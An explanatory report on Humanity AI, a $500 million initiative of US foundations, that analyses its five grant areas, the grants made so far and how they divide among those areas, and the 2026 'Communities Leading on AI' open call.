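# Humanity AI's grant priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security

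## What are Humanity AI's five areas, and what was each said to fund?

Humanity AI is a grant-making initiative of ten US foundations. They announced it on 14 October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years to give people outside the technology industry more say over the design, regulation and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The founders agreed to make grants in five issue areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security.

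The ten are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and Siegel Family Endowment. MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair the group, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). A steering committee of funders sets the group's direction, and its work is in the United States, according to Humanity AI's *Executive Director*, the job notice for its first head.

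Humanity AI's $500 million is small compared with the AI industry's funding. In Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, Mark Sullivan noted that a single start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, raised four times as much in its first funding round. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, told him that even all $9 billion of MacArthur's assets would not come close to what technology companies and their investors were putting in. The founders therefore do not present Humanity AI as a competitor to the AI companies. Michele Jawando, president of Omidyar Network, described the plan as bringing more people to a table where one or two now decide how the world should use AI.

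Six of Humanity AI's ten members (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard) had joined a similar effort two years earlier. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla joins philanthropic coalition, Vice President Harris to support public interest AI* (2023) announced that ten philanthropies had pledged $200 million on 1 November 2023 alongside Kamala Harris, then US vice-president. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* lists the pledge's five headings, which Harris supplied: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, the transparency and accountability of AI companies, and international rules.

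Democracy and work were headings in the 2023 pledge and again in 2025. Education and culture had no heading of their own in 2023. The four founders that were not part of the 2023 pledge are Doris Duke and Mellon, which fund the arts, and Lumina and Siegel, which fund education. The list of areas probably depended partly on which foundations took part.

### Two routes for the money

A founder can fund work through aligned grants or a pooled fund. An aligned grant comes from the foundation's own budget and goes to an organisation it chooses, in support of one or more of the areas. Members planned to start making these grants in autumn 2025. Members also pay into the pooled fund, from which Humanity AI itself makes grants, beginning in 2026. The two routes are not entirely separate, since Fast Company reported that members would take input from the group on their aligned grants.

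Humanity AI has no legal charity of its own. Its fiscal sponsor is Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that manages giving for other donors. The sponsor holds the pooled money and employs the small staff, and it reports in *Meet Our Team* that it does the same for over 100 projects.

The founders committed to making grants in "one or more" of the five areas, according to the launch release on the MacArthur Foundation's site. The Associated Press, in *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* (2025), reported this as a requirement to fund at least one. A foundation could therefore meet its obligation by funding only work on the arts. The rule sets no minimum for any area, so an area that few members care about could receive very little.

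Little is known about how the $500 million is divided. At launch, the founders did not break it down by area, by foundation, or between the pooled fund and aligned grants, and the figures individual members have released account for a small fraction of the total. Siegel Family Endowment committed $1 million to Humanity AI and said its aligned grants would be additional. Packard Foundation's grants database entry, *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors*, records $2.3 million over five years for the same purpose. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the pooled fund had committed a little over $18 million by May 2026, so other funders must have contributed or pledged much more than these two. The $18 million is still under 4 percent of the total. Unless the pool grows many times over, most of the $500 million will have to come through aligned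 grants, which each foundation decides for itself.

It is also unclear how much of the $500 million is new money. The founders spoke of "new investments" but did not publish what they already spent on AI. Siegel wrote that it would "continue" making aligned grants and said it had already given more than $10 million to organisations in the field. Palfrey told the Associated Press that MacArthur was increasing an existing grant to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. Some of the money would presumably have gone to the same organisations without Humanity AI.

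### The five areas as the founders worded them

MacArthur and Mellon published the same statement of the areas, with one or two sentences for each. Those sentences vary a lot in how much they pin down:

| Area | Harm named | Remedy named | Example given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | None | "New partnerships and frameworks" | None |
| Education | None | None | None |
| Humanities and culture | Theft of artists' and creators' work | Stronger ownership protections | None |
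| Labor and economy | Replacement of workers | None | None |
| Security | Innovation at the cost of safety | The "highest standards" for those who build and deploy AI | Driverless cars; automated decisions about credit and lending |

Omidyar Network published its own version the same day, with different and in places more specific wording. Because it is a co-chair, its version is useful evidence of what the founders intended.

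On democracy, the shared statement says the country needs new partnerships and frameworks for AI to protect democracy, rights and freedoms. It doesn't specify a threat, so the area could cover faked videos of candidates, police use of face recognition, errors in automated welfare decisions, and almost any other work on AI and government. Omidyar Network narrowed it somewhat, to transparency and accountability in the use of AI, fair access to trustworthy information, free expression and civic participation. Under that description, grants would plausibly pay for journalism about AI, audits of the software that public agencies use, and projects that help citizens take part in decisions about it. The 2023 funders were more concrete. In Ford's account of that pledge, they listed defending free and fair elections and fighting disinformation among the things they were paying for. The 2025 wording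 mentions neither elections nor disinformation.

The education statement is the least specific of the five. The founders want the best interests of all students to shape the use of AI in teaching, so that it widens access to knowledge and strengthens how people learn. They do not mention schools, colleges or any particular product. They seem to worry that institutions will adopt AI on terms that suit its sellers, or that only some students will benefit. As an example of wider access, the Associated Press cited AI that helps students with visual, speech, language or hearing impairments do tasks that come easily to others. Guidance for colleges on what to buy and studies of whether students learn more with a given tool would both fit this area. Access and learning can conflict, because a chatbot that answers any homework question gives students more access to knowledge but may mean they learn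 less. The founders did not say which they would put first.

The statement on humanities and culture is the only one that includes a legal remedy. Generative AI systems produce text, images, music or video after training on very large collections of existing work, much of it used without the makers' permission. The founders wrote that artists were asking how others would value their contributions and whether the law would protect their intellectual property. They propose to protect that work from theft and strengthen ownership protections. The founders take a side by using the word "theft", because AI companies have argued in US courts that training on copyrighted work is lawful. Jawando gave Fast Company the example of technology that lets actors keep control of their image and work when anyone can copy and remix them with AI. Legal advocacy on copyright would also fit the area.

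The same statement is precise about ownership but doesn't mention the humanities in the usual sense of history, literature or philosophy. Its other claim is that AI enhances human creativity and does not replace it. The founders may not all have been equally keen on that. In the introduction to the release, they look forward to a future in which AI "enhances human creativity", but the copy in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) adds the words "if used", which are missing from MacArthur's copy.

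In labor and the economy, the founders want employers to use AI to enhance how people work, not to replace them. The line between the two is unclear, since a program that lets one clerk do the work of two enhances one job and removes another. The two versions of the statement also suggest different remedies. In the shared release, the use of AI has to change, which could mean work on employers' choices, labor law or collective bargaining. Omidyar Network wrote of equipping workers with the tools to thrive in a changing economy, which sounds more like training. One planned grantee, the Berkeley Labor Center, suggests that the founders had both in mind. Fast Company described its work as measuring AI's effects on the workforce and training union organizers, so that workers can help decide how their workplaces apply AI. Palfrey told the Associated Press that his own concern was opportunity for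 people early in their careers, whatever their level of education.

Security is the only area with examples. A driverless car can injure someone, and an automated credit decision can wrongly refuse someone a loan. Most lawyers would treat the loan case as consumer protection or civil rights. In both cases, a company uses an automated system on people who have little means of checking it, and the founders want those who build and deploy such systems held to the highest standards. Product testing, privacy advocacy and legal work on discriminatory software would all qualify. The founders also used "security" in other senses. In the introduction to the release they mention risks to national security along with digital and physical safety, while Omidyar Network wrote of AI security risks in critical sectors "like climate and energy". Neither version mentions very capable systems that act against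 human intentions, a central worry in AI safety.

None of the five areas is devoted to the environment, although the founders raised it more than once. Palfrey spoke of putting "people and the planet first", and Siegel listed AI's demand for electricity and water among the questions that Humanity AI exists to ask. The closest mention in either version of the list is Omidyar Network's phrase about climate and energy.

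### How the areas match the founders' existing work

Culture has the clearest backing. Mellon describes itself as the largest supporter of the arts and humanities in the country. The Doris Duke Foundation has given more than $40 million since 2012 to dance, jazz and theater artists through a single set of awards (Doris Duke Foundation, *What does abundant creativity require?*). In 2025 it announced the winners on May Day to make the point that artists are workers (Doris Duke Foundation, *Protecting Artists' Livelihoods*), so a grant to protect performers from AI imitation could count toward both culture and work. In January 2026 it joined Mozilla in a $6.5 million commitment to give performing artists a part in developing technology (Doris Duke Foundation, *Announcing a Multi-foundation $6.5M Commitment*, 2026).

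Lumina and Siegel fit the education area. Lumina works on learning after high school. Siegel lists its fields as learning, workforce and infrastructure, so it also fits the labor area. MacArthur is newer to labor. Its established programs deal with climate change, criminal justice, local news and corruption in Nigeria, but at the launch it said it was hiring a director for AI Opportunity, a new program on who creates, uses and benefits from AI, with a focus on the economy and the workforce.

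Several founders have aims that could fit the democracy area. Ford describes its mission as fighting inequality and strengthening democratic values. Omidyar Network wants digital technology to spread power more widely, and the Kapor Foundation presented its part in the 2023 pledge as work for equity in AI. Packard's $2.3 million came from its program on democracy, rights and governance, so Packard seems to have classified all of Humanity AI as democracy work.

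No founder focuses on security the way Mellon focuses on the arts. Mozilla is perhaps the closest, having long funded work on an open internet and on what it calls trustworthy AI. This matters under the "one or more" rule because, if foundations mostly fund what they already know, some members will fund culture and education by habit, while security will depend on members taking up something new or on the pooled fund filling the gap.

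### Who the founders expected to pay

Palfrey said in the launch release that the recipients would include technologists, researchers and advocates. Jawando gave Fast Company a longer list, which added young people, and explained that these people would raise the issues in public, so that policymakers would feel able to act and create incentives for companies to do the right thing. On that theory, it makes sense to fund advocacy and research even in areas such as culture and labor, where one might expect the money to go directly to artists or workers. Besides the Berkeley Labor Center, the magazine named two planned recipients: the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which defends people's right to data privacy, and AI Now, which gives lawmakers technical advice that does not come from the industry.

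At the launch, Siegel also published three "strategic priorities" that cut across the five areas. The first is talent, meaning widening the group of people who make the key decisions about AI. The second is public voice, meaning support for organisations that bring affected communities together so that those in power cannot ignore them. The third is public good, which covers shared resources such as publicly owned datasets and computing power, as well as clear rules against the most harmful uses of AI. A dataset or a computing cluster costs far more than a policy paper, but the founders did not say how they would divide the $500 million between building such resources and advocacy.

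## Who has received grants, and which areas does their work serve?

Two rounds of grants have followed the launch, one from MacArthur's own budget and one from the pooled fund. They total $18 million for 17 organisations, most of which do policy research or advocacy. Of the five areas, democracy and security have received the most so far, and education and culture very little. More than two-fifths of the money supported work too general to place in any one area.

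### MacArthur's aligned grants

After the launch, the MacArthur Foundation announced eight aligned grants worth $10 million. The three largest, at $2 million each, went to:

- the AI Now Institute, to expand its work on national security and AI;
- the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, for an initiative that helps decision-makers understand how AI is changing society and write policy for it;
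- the London School of Economics, for a global forum on AI and social science.

Three more organisations received $1 million each. New America, another think tank, is using its grant for an international series of talks on AI and for related work on geopolitics. The Pulitzer Center is expanding its AI Accountability Network, which supports and connects journalists who report on the effects of AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, an economic research group, is working on how to measure AI's effects on the economy and the workforce.

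The two smallest grants were $500,000 each. One went to Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, for work on civic engagement and public conversations about AI. The other went to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group to build AI infrastructure that civil society organisations can use.

MacArthur wrote that the grants fit "one or more" of the five areas but did not say which grant fits which area. It also gave Humanity AI two aims beyond those areas, advancing knowledge and building infrastructure for AI in the public interest. The London grant and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group grant arguably belong under those aims. The London grant went abroad, although Humanity AI's work is in the United States.

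Security is the only area in which none of the founders specializes. It received $3 million from MacArthur, if New America's work on geopolitics counts as security. That money supports work on relations between states rather than on the everyday harms the founders gave as examples.

### The first grants from the pooled fund

Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants on 12 May 2026. The version of the announcement on the Ford Foundation's site has the fullest list, with $500,000 for each of ten organisations and $3 million for a new program called AI Civics, a total of $8 million. Humanity AI set aside another $10 million the same day for an open call.

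The 12 grantees Ford mentioned appear to be the ten organisations plus Data & Society, which leads AI Civics, and its partner, the Digital Public Library of America (DPLA), which works with libraries across the country. Data & Society (2026) reported that it would receive $2 million, and DPLA announced $1.1 million, according to Japan's National Diet Library, in *米国デジタル公共図書館(DPLA)、Humanity AIから110万ドルの助成金を受領*. If both figures are right, the partners' share is $3.1 million and the whole round is $8.1 million. That would explain why Humanity AI described its new grants as "more than" $18 million when its rounded figures add up to exactly $18 million.

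Four of the ten $500,000 grants support efforts to hold companies or governments accountable. AI Now received a second grant, this time for policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government. The Center for Democracy and Technology works with legislators and regulators on civil rights and liberties. TechEquity presses the technology industry over its economic effects, and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice seeks accountability and repair for harm from digital technology, including AI.

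Another four support research, discussion or reporting. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, received its grant for LEAD AI, which produces policy analysis and promotes public discussion. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) connects researchers whose work starts from their own communities. Partnership on AI brings together academics, civil society groups, companies and the media for joint research. The Pulitzer Center received a second grant to train and connect journalists. The other two grantees are Student Defense and Kinfolk Tech.

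Most of the stated purposes read like mission statements, and Ford called the ten "organizational grants". The recipients therefore probably have considerable freedom in how they spend the money, which makes it hard to say what each $500,000 will buy. Partnership on AI (2026), for example, responded to its grant by listing three questions it was already working on. It is asking how workers can steer AI toward higher incomes and less inequality, how AI systems can help people tell what is authentic, and how to assess new technologies such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) early enough for precautions and rules to make a difference. These questions fall under at least three of the five areas.

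AI Civics, Student Defense's project and Kinfolk Tech are easier to examine, because each has published plans or describes its work in some detail.

### AI Civics: meetings in libraries

AI Civics accounts for three-eighths of the pooled money. Data & Society plans to run the program for two years and wants people to know how to influence local decisions about how AI is used around them. Meg Young, who leads the program, said that schools and workplaces were rapidly bringing in AI without consulting students, families or workers, and that many people felt they could only react.

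In the first phase, the two partners will bring communities together in libraries. Data & Society then intends to seek partners among labor organisations, faith groups and educational communities, and eventually to lay the groundwork for a national coalition. The idea came partly from a series of public events Data & Society held with a branch of the New York Public Library in autumn 2025. Audience members talked about AI's hidden costs and asked for accessible ways to take part in governing it.

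The partners emphasize different things. On the program's web page, *AI Civics*, Data & Society describes AI as "a domain of civic life rather than a tool to be mastered" and says it wants the public to exert political power over AI systems and technology platforms. DPLA aims to help libraries work out how to adopt AI and to help the public use and evaluate the tools, according to the National Diet Library. A class on checking a chatbot's answers would meet DPLA's aim for the public, but Data & Society's aim would need something more like residents questioning a school board about a contract with a software company.

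A library can host both, but the first is much easier to deliver. Data & Society did not give a number of libraries or name a particular local decision when it announced the program, so there is little to measure it against yet. Of the five areas, the program fits democracy best, followed by education.

### SHAPE AI: rules for colleges

Student Defense is a legal non-profit that uses lawsuits and advocacy to protect students in higher education. It launched SHAPE AI (Safeguarding Higher Ed through AI Practices and Ethics) on 25 September 2025, less than three weeks before Humanity AI's launch. Student Defense (2025) planned to write guidance for colleges on using AI in areas including recruitment, admissions, student support and mental health services.

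Student Defense's *AI is Rapidly Transforming Higher Education* lists the project's four working groups and their members. The groups cover the path from recruitment to financial aid, support for enrolled students, teaching, and preparation for work. Their members include staff from California's community colleges, Alabama State University, Stanford, and the University of Michigan's law school.

In April 2026 the project published a Student AI Bill of Rights. According to eCampus News' *Students need more than AI access* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the document, it has five articles. Students would have a right to:

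- know when a college is using AI;
- have a person review high-stakes decisions, such as admission, financial aid or expulsion;
- own their work and data;
- have protection from biased or unreliable systems;
- share in AI's educational benefits.

Under the third article, enrolling does not give the college or a supplier permission to profit from a student's essays or personal data. The document is a proposal that colleges do not have to adopt.

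Student Defense has also written guidance on admissions. Its president, Aaron Ament, said in an interview for Causeartist's *Responsible AI, Student Protection, and the Future of Higher Education* that the organisation had used public records requests to ask state colleges and universities for their policies on AI in admissions, and that none had sent back a clear one. This is decent evidence that rules are missing, but it doesn't show how many of those colleges use AI to assess applicants. The guidance recommends that colleges keep a person responsible for every major decision, tell applicants in advance if AI will be used, set written rules for how staff may use it, train staff, and limit what suppliers can do with student data.

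Humanity AI's $500,000 came after SHAPE AI had produced the bill of rights, and Student Defense (2026) said it would use the money to develop the project further. Ament told Causeartist that more guidance was coming on student support, teaching and preparation for work.

The Ford Foundation says the project focuses on "under-resourced schools", meaning colleges and universities. Student Defense did not mention that focus when it announced the grant. A college with no spare lawyers or technical staff would probably gain the most from ready-made rules, but it would still need money for AI tools. Ament argued that even a $20 monthly subscription is a real barrier for some students and that colleges should consider supplying AI to everyone, as they supply libraries and computer labs. The poorest colleges would find it hardest to afford this.

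David Nahmias, Omidyar Network's director of programs and policy, sits on SHAPE AI's advisory board, which closely ties a grantee to a co-chair of the initiative that funds it. Student Defense did not name him among the advisers at the project's launch, when it said that its advisers take part as individuals and do not represent their employers. Nothing suggests that his role affected the grant.

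### Kinfolk Tech: community history

Kinfolk Tech, in Brooklyn, makes monuments in augmented reality, which adds digital images to a phone camera's view of a real place. The work began in 2017, during the arguments over Confederate monuments, according to *idris brewster* (2025), Ashoka's profile of Kinfolk's co-founder. He and his friends placed a digital statue of Toussaint Louverture, the Haitian revolutionary, over New York's statue of Christopher Columbus.

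Kinfolk also holds workshops in which residents, archivists and artists recover local history and design memorials for it. At a park in Atlanta, participants collected stories about the enslaved people who built the park's quarry, and they designed eight proposals for digital memorials. In 2025 Kinfolk's staff still uploaded all such material by hand, and Ashoka reported that the staff wanted communities to be able to add their own.

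They seem to have made progress on that by the summer of 2026. In *We The People*, an article in Kinfolk's newsletter, Baker invited readers to try an early version of Community Voice, a free website where people can store and share stories, photographs and other records of their history. Kinfolk describes the site as "consent-centered" and planned to change it based on the first users' feedback. Baker did not mention Humanity AI's grant, so it is unclear whether the grant is paying for the site.

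She did not mention AI either, and it does not appear in Humanity AI's stated purpose for the grant, "to reimagine how people remember through art, technology and collective power". Kinfolk's archive fits the founders' idea that people should control what happens to their own material, but it won't help a musician or an illustrator whose work is in a company's training data.

Humanity AI's grant is also one-seventh the size of an earlier grant to Kinfolk. Mellon Foundation's *Kinfolk Tech Foundation*, an entry in its grants database, records $3.5 million over three years from February 2024 for the same app and archive.

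### How the money divides among the areas

Neither MacArthur nor Humanity AI assigned each grant to an area, so the author sorted the grants in this table based on their stated purposes. Each grant appears once, under the area it fits best.

| Best-fitting area | Recipient | Amount | Route | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Democracy: $4m** | Data & Society with DPLA | $3m | Pooled fund | AI Civics; also education |
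| | Data & Society | $0.5m | MacArthur | Civic engagement and public conversations |
| | Center for Democracy and Technology | $0.5m | Pooled fund | Civil rights and liberties |
| **Education: $0.5m** | Student Defense | $0.5m | Pooled fund | SHAPE AI |
| **Humanities and culture: $0.5m** | Kinfolk Tech | $0.5m | Pooled fund | Memory, art and technology; also democracy |
| **Labor and economy: $1.5m** | Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1m | MacArthur | Measuring AI's economic effects |
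| | TechEquity | $0.5m | Pooled fund | Industry's economic effects |
| **Security: $3.5m** | AI Now Institute | $2m | MacArthur | National security and AI |
| | New America | $1m | MacArthur | Global dialogue and geopolitics |
| | Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $0.5m | Pooled fund | Accountability and repair for harms |
| **Several areas: $8m** | Brookings Institution | $2m | MacArthur | General AI policy |
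| | London School of Economics | $2m | MacArthur | Forum on AI and social science |
| | Pulitzer Center | $1.5m | Both | Journalism about AI |
| | AI Now Institute | $0.5m | Pooled fund | Labor, climate and government |
| | Council on Foreign Relations | $0.5m | Pooled fund | General AI policy |
| | DAIR | $0.5m | Pooled fund | Community-driven research |
| | Partnership on AI | $0.5m | Pooled fund | Joint research with industry and others |
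| | Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $0.5m | MacArthur | AI infrastructure for civil society |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Omidyar Network's description of the democracy area included access to trustworthy information, so the Pulitzer Center's journalism could count there, raising democracy to $5.5 million. AI Civics could be classified mainly as public education, which would move $3 million out of democracy. Culture ranks at or near the bottom under any reasonable classification.

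General policy research and journalism are hard to assign to one area because their subjects change. Brookings may publish a paper on jobs one month and one on elections the next, and a reporter in the Pulitzer Center's network may investigate a welfare agency's software or a weapons contract. Grants for this work can serve any of the five areas, but nobody can tell from them how much attention labor, for example, will eventually get.

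Support for education is limited and narrow in scope. The only grant for the use of AI in formal education concerns colleges, and neither round includes a project specifically for primary or secondary schools, although the founders wrote of the best interests of "all students" at the launch. Labor received two dedicated grants totalling $1.5 million, and the broader work at AI Now and Partnership on AI also partly covers it. Both dedicated grants went to organisations that study the economy or put pressure on companies, and neither is for retraining or organising workers.

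### Who the recipients are

Think tanks and research institutes are the largest group among the 17 recipients, followed by advocacy organisations. One recipient is devoted to journalism. Neither list includes a union. The London School of Economics is the only teaching institution, and its grant funds a forum on social science. Kinfolk is the closest to an artists' organisation.

This mix fits the founders' plan to influence policymakers through researchers and advocates. Ford wrote that each pooled grantee already had a "deep ability to shape the conversation on AI", which favours organisations with a reputation and contacts. Three of them received grants by both routes. AI Now and Data & Society each have $2.5 million and the Pulitzer Center has $1.5 million, which together is more than a third of the money.

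Siegel Endowment, one of the founders, wrote in *Who Controls AI?* that the pooled grants "aren't grants for thought pieces about what AI should be" and that the recipients were shifting the balance of power. That description fits TechEquity and Student Defense, which confront companies and colleges directly, but it fits the Council on Foreign Relations poorly, because its grant is for producing ideas and analysis and promoting discussion. Siegel Endowment also grouped the grantees by what they do, such as policy advocacy, grassroots research or practical guidance, rather than by the five areas. The areas may matter less to the people choosing grantees than they did in the launch announcement.

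Of the three recipients that Fast Company named at the launch, AI Now has received grants, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Berkeley Labor Center appear in neither round. Berkeley's training for union organisers is the kind of work that the labor area lacks. Another member may have paid for the training separately.

### How far the grants go toward $500 million

The $18 million in the table is 3.6 percent of the founders' commitment. (Humanity AI's own "$18 million" from May is a different sum: the $8 million in pooled grants plus the $10 million for the open call.) Adding the open call brings the total to $28 million, or 5.6 percent. At an even pace, the founders would spend $100 million a year, and the first of their five years ended in October 2026.

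The real total is probably higher, because members can make aligned grants without publicising them as such. Siegel's and Packard's contributions to the pooled fund don't belong in the total, since the pool pays them out again as grants.

Members have announced other work on technology and culture that would fit Humanity AI's areas, such as the Doris Duke Foundation and Mozilla's $6.5 million commitment of January 2026. In July, the Doris Duke Foundation (2026) announced five grants with Ford for technology in the performing arts, worth more than $4 million over five years. These may overlap with the January commitment. Mellon gave $5 million to HathiTrust, a digital library of scanned books, for AI services that help scholars and the public use its collection (NISO, *HathiTrust Awarded $5 Million Grant to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

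It is unclear whether the foundations count any of this toward the $500 million. If they do, culture has received at least $12 million and is by far the best-funded of the five areas.

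## What does the 2026 open call fund, and which areas does it leave out?

Humanity AI's first open call, "Communities Leading on AI", offers $10 million in grants. Applications opened on 10 September 2026 and closed on 21 October. Projects had to concern education, labor and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. Democracy and security, the two areas that had received the most money until then, were not eligible.

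Most of the earlier pooled grants went to established research and advocacy organisations. In the 2026 open call, Humanity AI asked instead for "community-led" projects. The *Open Call for Proposals* defines these as projects in which the people most affected by the technology set the goals, shape the approach and drive the work. Consulting them isn't enough, so a think tank that interviewed 200 teachers and then wrote its own recommendations would probably not qualify.

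Humanity AI also invited people who had not thought they had any part in shaping AI. In May, Siegel Endowment had set out the principle that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in it.

### How the three areas changed

The October 2025 wording below comes from MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

| Area | October 2025 | September 2026 | Applicants sought |
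|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Serve "all students", expand access to knowledge, strengthen learning | Serve "students, educators, and communities", develop and expand knowledge, strengthen learning, guard against risks | Students, educators and organisations that represent them |
| Labor and economy | Enhance how people work, not replace them; an economy in which all can thrive | Enhance workers, not replace them; an economy in which all have what they need to thrive | Workers and worker-focused organisations |
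| Humanities, arts and culture | Enhance creativity; protect creators from theft; strengthen ownership | Enhance creativity and "understanding of the human experience"; protect creators' work | Artists, writers, scholars, heritage workers and organisations that represent them |

The education priority changed the most. The founders originally mentioned only students, so a teacher who objected to marking essays with AI had to argue that it was bad for the class. Now educators' own interests count as well. The mention of risks is also new. Humanity AI doesn't list specific risks, but a project on leaks of pupils' records or on students who rely too heavily on chatbots would plausibly fit.

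The culture area now includes the humanities, so a historian or an archivist can apply as a scholar or heritage worker. Its description no longer contains the words "theft" and "ownership". This probably doesn't mean a softer position on copyright, because both words had already disappeared from the short list of areas in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, which announced the foundation's aligned grants. Tech Jobs for Good's *Humanity AI*, a profile on a jobs site, has the shortened list and a longer passage that still contains both words. A campaign by illustrators against unlicensed training still seems eligible as protection of their work.

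The labor area has barely changed since the 2025 statement. The call's web page refers to enhancing "workers", while the 2025 statement referred to how people work, but the press release for the call (Humanity AI, 2026) keeps the older phrase, so the difference probably doesn't matter.

### Three approaches

Each project must fit an area and take one of three approaches. Humanity AI gave examples of each and said it was open to others.

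The first is shaping how AI is built, governed and used. Communities and advocates would strengthen the limits on AI or help write its rules, at any level from local to national. In one example, a coalition of educators sets AI guidelines for schools through a deliberative assembly, whose members study and discuss a question before making recommendations. In the other, workers organise for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace. The second is more demanding because an employer has to agree to the standards or a legislature has to impose them, while an assembly can finish its guidelines even if no one adopts them.

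"Building AI on community terms" is the technical approach. Humanity AI wants AI and infrastructure that communities shape and control, as an alternative to closed models owned by for-profit companies. Its examples are:

- evaluations that focus on overlooked communities;
- ways to audit whether AI systems work as intended;
- datasets built with broad participation and consent;
- artistic projects that reimagine, audit or challenge AI systems.

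An evaluation of this kind might test how well a school's speech-recognition software understands children who stammer. Humanity AI prioritizes infrastructure over finished products. It may consider a product that takes a novel approach and fills a gap, but the applicant must design it with the community that will use it. The preference makes sense at this scale of funding, because several groups can reuse a dataset or a test, while an app needs maintenance long after the grant ends.

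The third approach is challenging AI that doesn't serve communities. In these projects, people push back against systems they feel others have imposed on them. Humanity AI gives the examples of artists who use creative work to confront dominant narratives about AI and a coalition of workers who challenge AI surveillance on the job. Success could mean that an employer stops using a system. Projects under any approach are eligible whether or not they use AI.

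### What happens to democracy and security?

Some work that would have fitted the democracy area can still get money, because the call treats governance as a method that applicants can use in any of the three eligible areas. An assembly that writes rules for AI is arguably one of the "new partnerships and frameworks" the founders wanted in 2025, but its rules have to concern one of those areas. Students could apply to contest face recognition in their school, for example, but residents who object to the police using the same software on their street would struggle to find an area that fits. So would a group working against faked videos of election candidates.

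The founders' own examples of security problems also have little place in the open call. Truck drivers could apply to challenge driverless trucks as a threat to their jobs, but pedestrians worried about being hit by one could not easily apply. Automated lending is less clear, since borrowers might argue that fair credit is part of an economy in which everyone has what they need. But in that area Humanity AI is particularly interested in projects led by workers, so a borrowers' group would probably be at a disadvantage.

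Humanity AI gave no reason for leaving out democracy and security, either when it first named the three areas in July or when it opened the call. It described the three as central to its work but did not say the other two were less important. According to the Ford Foundation, Humanity AI had not yet announced the areas when it promised the call in May.

In both the July announcement and the September press release, Humanity AI describes its general work as supporting efforts that prioritise the economy, security and creativity. The September release therefore lists security as a priority of the initiative but excludes it from the call. Education is eligible for the call but missing from the general description, and democracy is missing from both.

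The description doesn't seem to replace the five areas. Tech Jobs for Good has an older version that lists the economy, security and creativity first, then all five areas. In that version, Humanity AI blames Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" approach for widespread harm and says that AI can mimic art but can't create human emotion. Members can also still fund democracy and security through aligned grants.

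The call could still change the balance of funding considerably. Judging by their stated purposes, earlier grants provided $7.5 million for democracy and security and $2.5 million for the three eligible areas, excluding grants that serve several areas. If Humanity AI awards the full $10 million, the total for the three eligible areas will rise to $12.5 million.

### A new director with a background in democracy

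Beth Goldberg became Humanity AI's first executive director on 29 July 2026. She had spent eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a Google incubator that makes free and open-source technology, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). Before that she worked on human rights safeguards for internet infrastructure at Article 19 and on access to information under authoritarian governments at Freedom House. She also teaches a graduate course at Yale on AI and democracy.

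In Bowling Green, Kentucky, she worked with residents and elected officials to design a digital town hall that used AI. Omidyar Network calls it the largest in America. The project resembles what the call is meant to support, but a similar one on a town's general affairs would now be hard to fit into any of the three areas.

The announcement of Goldberg's appointment already listed those areas, so the funders had probably chosen them before she took over. In her statement that day, she said people have little say in how AI shapes "our livelihoods, our classrooms, and our democracy".

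In September, she described the call in terms closer to its actual scope. She said that companies build AI for individuals and enterprises, while people design public-interest technology collectively in the schools, workplaces and cultural institutions where they use it. She hoped the projects would show what a better future looks like "with AI or without it". Her argument is a reason to fund work in those three settings, but it doesn't explain why the call leaves out city halls and courts.

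### Who can apply, and for what

Applicants must be based in the United States and work with communities there. The lead organisation needs 501(c)(3) status, the main tax category for US charities. Individuals can apply through a fiscal sponsor or another charity with that status.

US unions are generally 501(c)(5) organizations rather than charities, so a union would normally need a charity to lead its application, even though Humanity AI is looking for worker-led projects. Many worker centers, which support non-union workers, are charities and could lead an application themselves.

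Humanity AI excludes three kinds of project:

- AI literacy, which mainly gives people the knowledge and skills to use AI tools;
- AI adoption, which mainly promotes the spread of particular tools;
- research that doesn't also advance community leadership and action.

These exclusions fit poorly with TechRepublic's *Humanity AI Opens $10M Grant Call* (2026), whose headline presented the initiative as a response to unequal access to AI. The article cited research by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank on the uneven economic effects of generative AI, particularly where poor internet access limits who can become more productive. But a project to supply a poor district with chatbot subscriptions would probably count as adoption, which these exclusions rule out. The call is for people who want influence over AI, including some who may want less AI.

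When an AI model is central to a project's methods or to what it will produce, Humanity AI gives priority to projects that use open-weight or open-source models over those that use closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run and adapt it. Open-source usually means the developer also publishes the code, and sometimes information about the training data.

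A community with its own copy of a model can keep sensitive records on its own computers and continue using the same version even if the developer withdraws it. It still has no say over how the developer trained the model, and it needs someone with the skill and equipment to run it. The preference does not rule out closed models. A group that used a commercial chatbot to translate its leaflets would probably not be at a disadvantage, because the chatbot would not be central to the project.

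### How many projects can $10 million support?

Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million. Humanity AI divides them into three tiers, mainly to help applicants decide how much to ask for. The last column shows how many grants Humanity AI could make if it spent the whole $10 million in one tier.

| Tier | Size of grant | Suggested uses | Possible number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $75,000 to $150,000 | An individual's focused project; a small pilot | 66 to 133 |
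| Two | $150,000 to $500,000 | A defined project with full-time staff; a partnership with substantial costs | 20 to 66 |
| Three | $500,000 to $1 million | A large coalition; a multi-year technical project | 10 to 20 |

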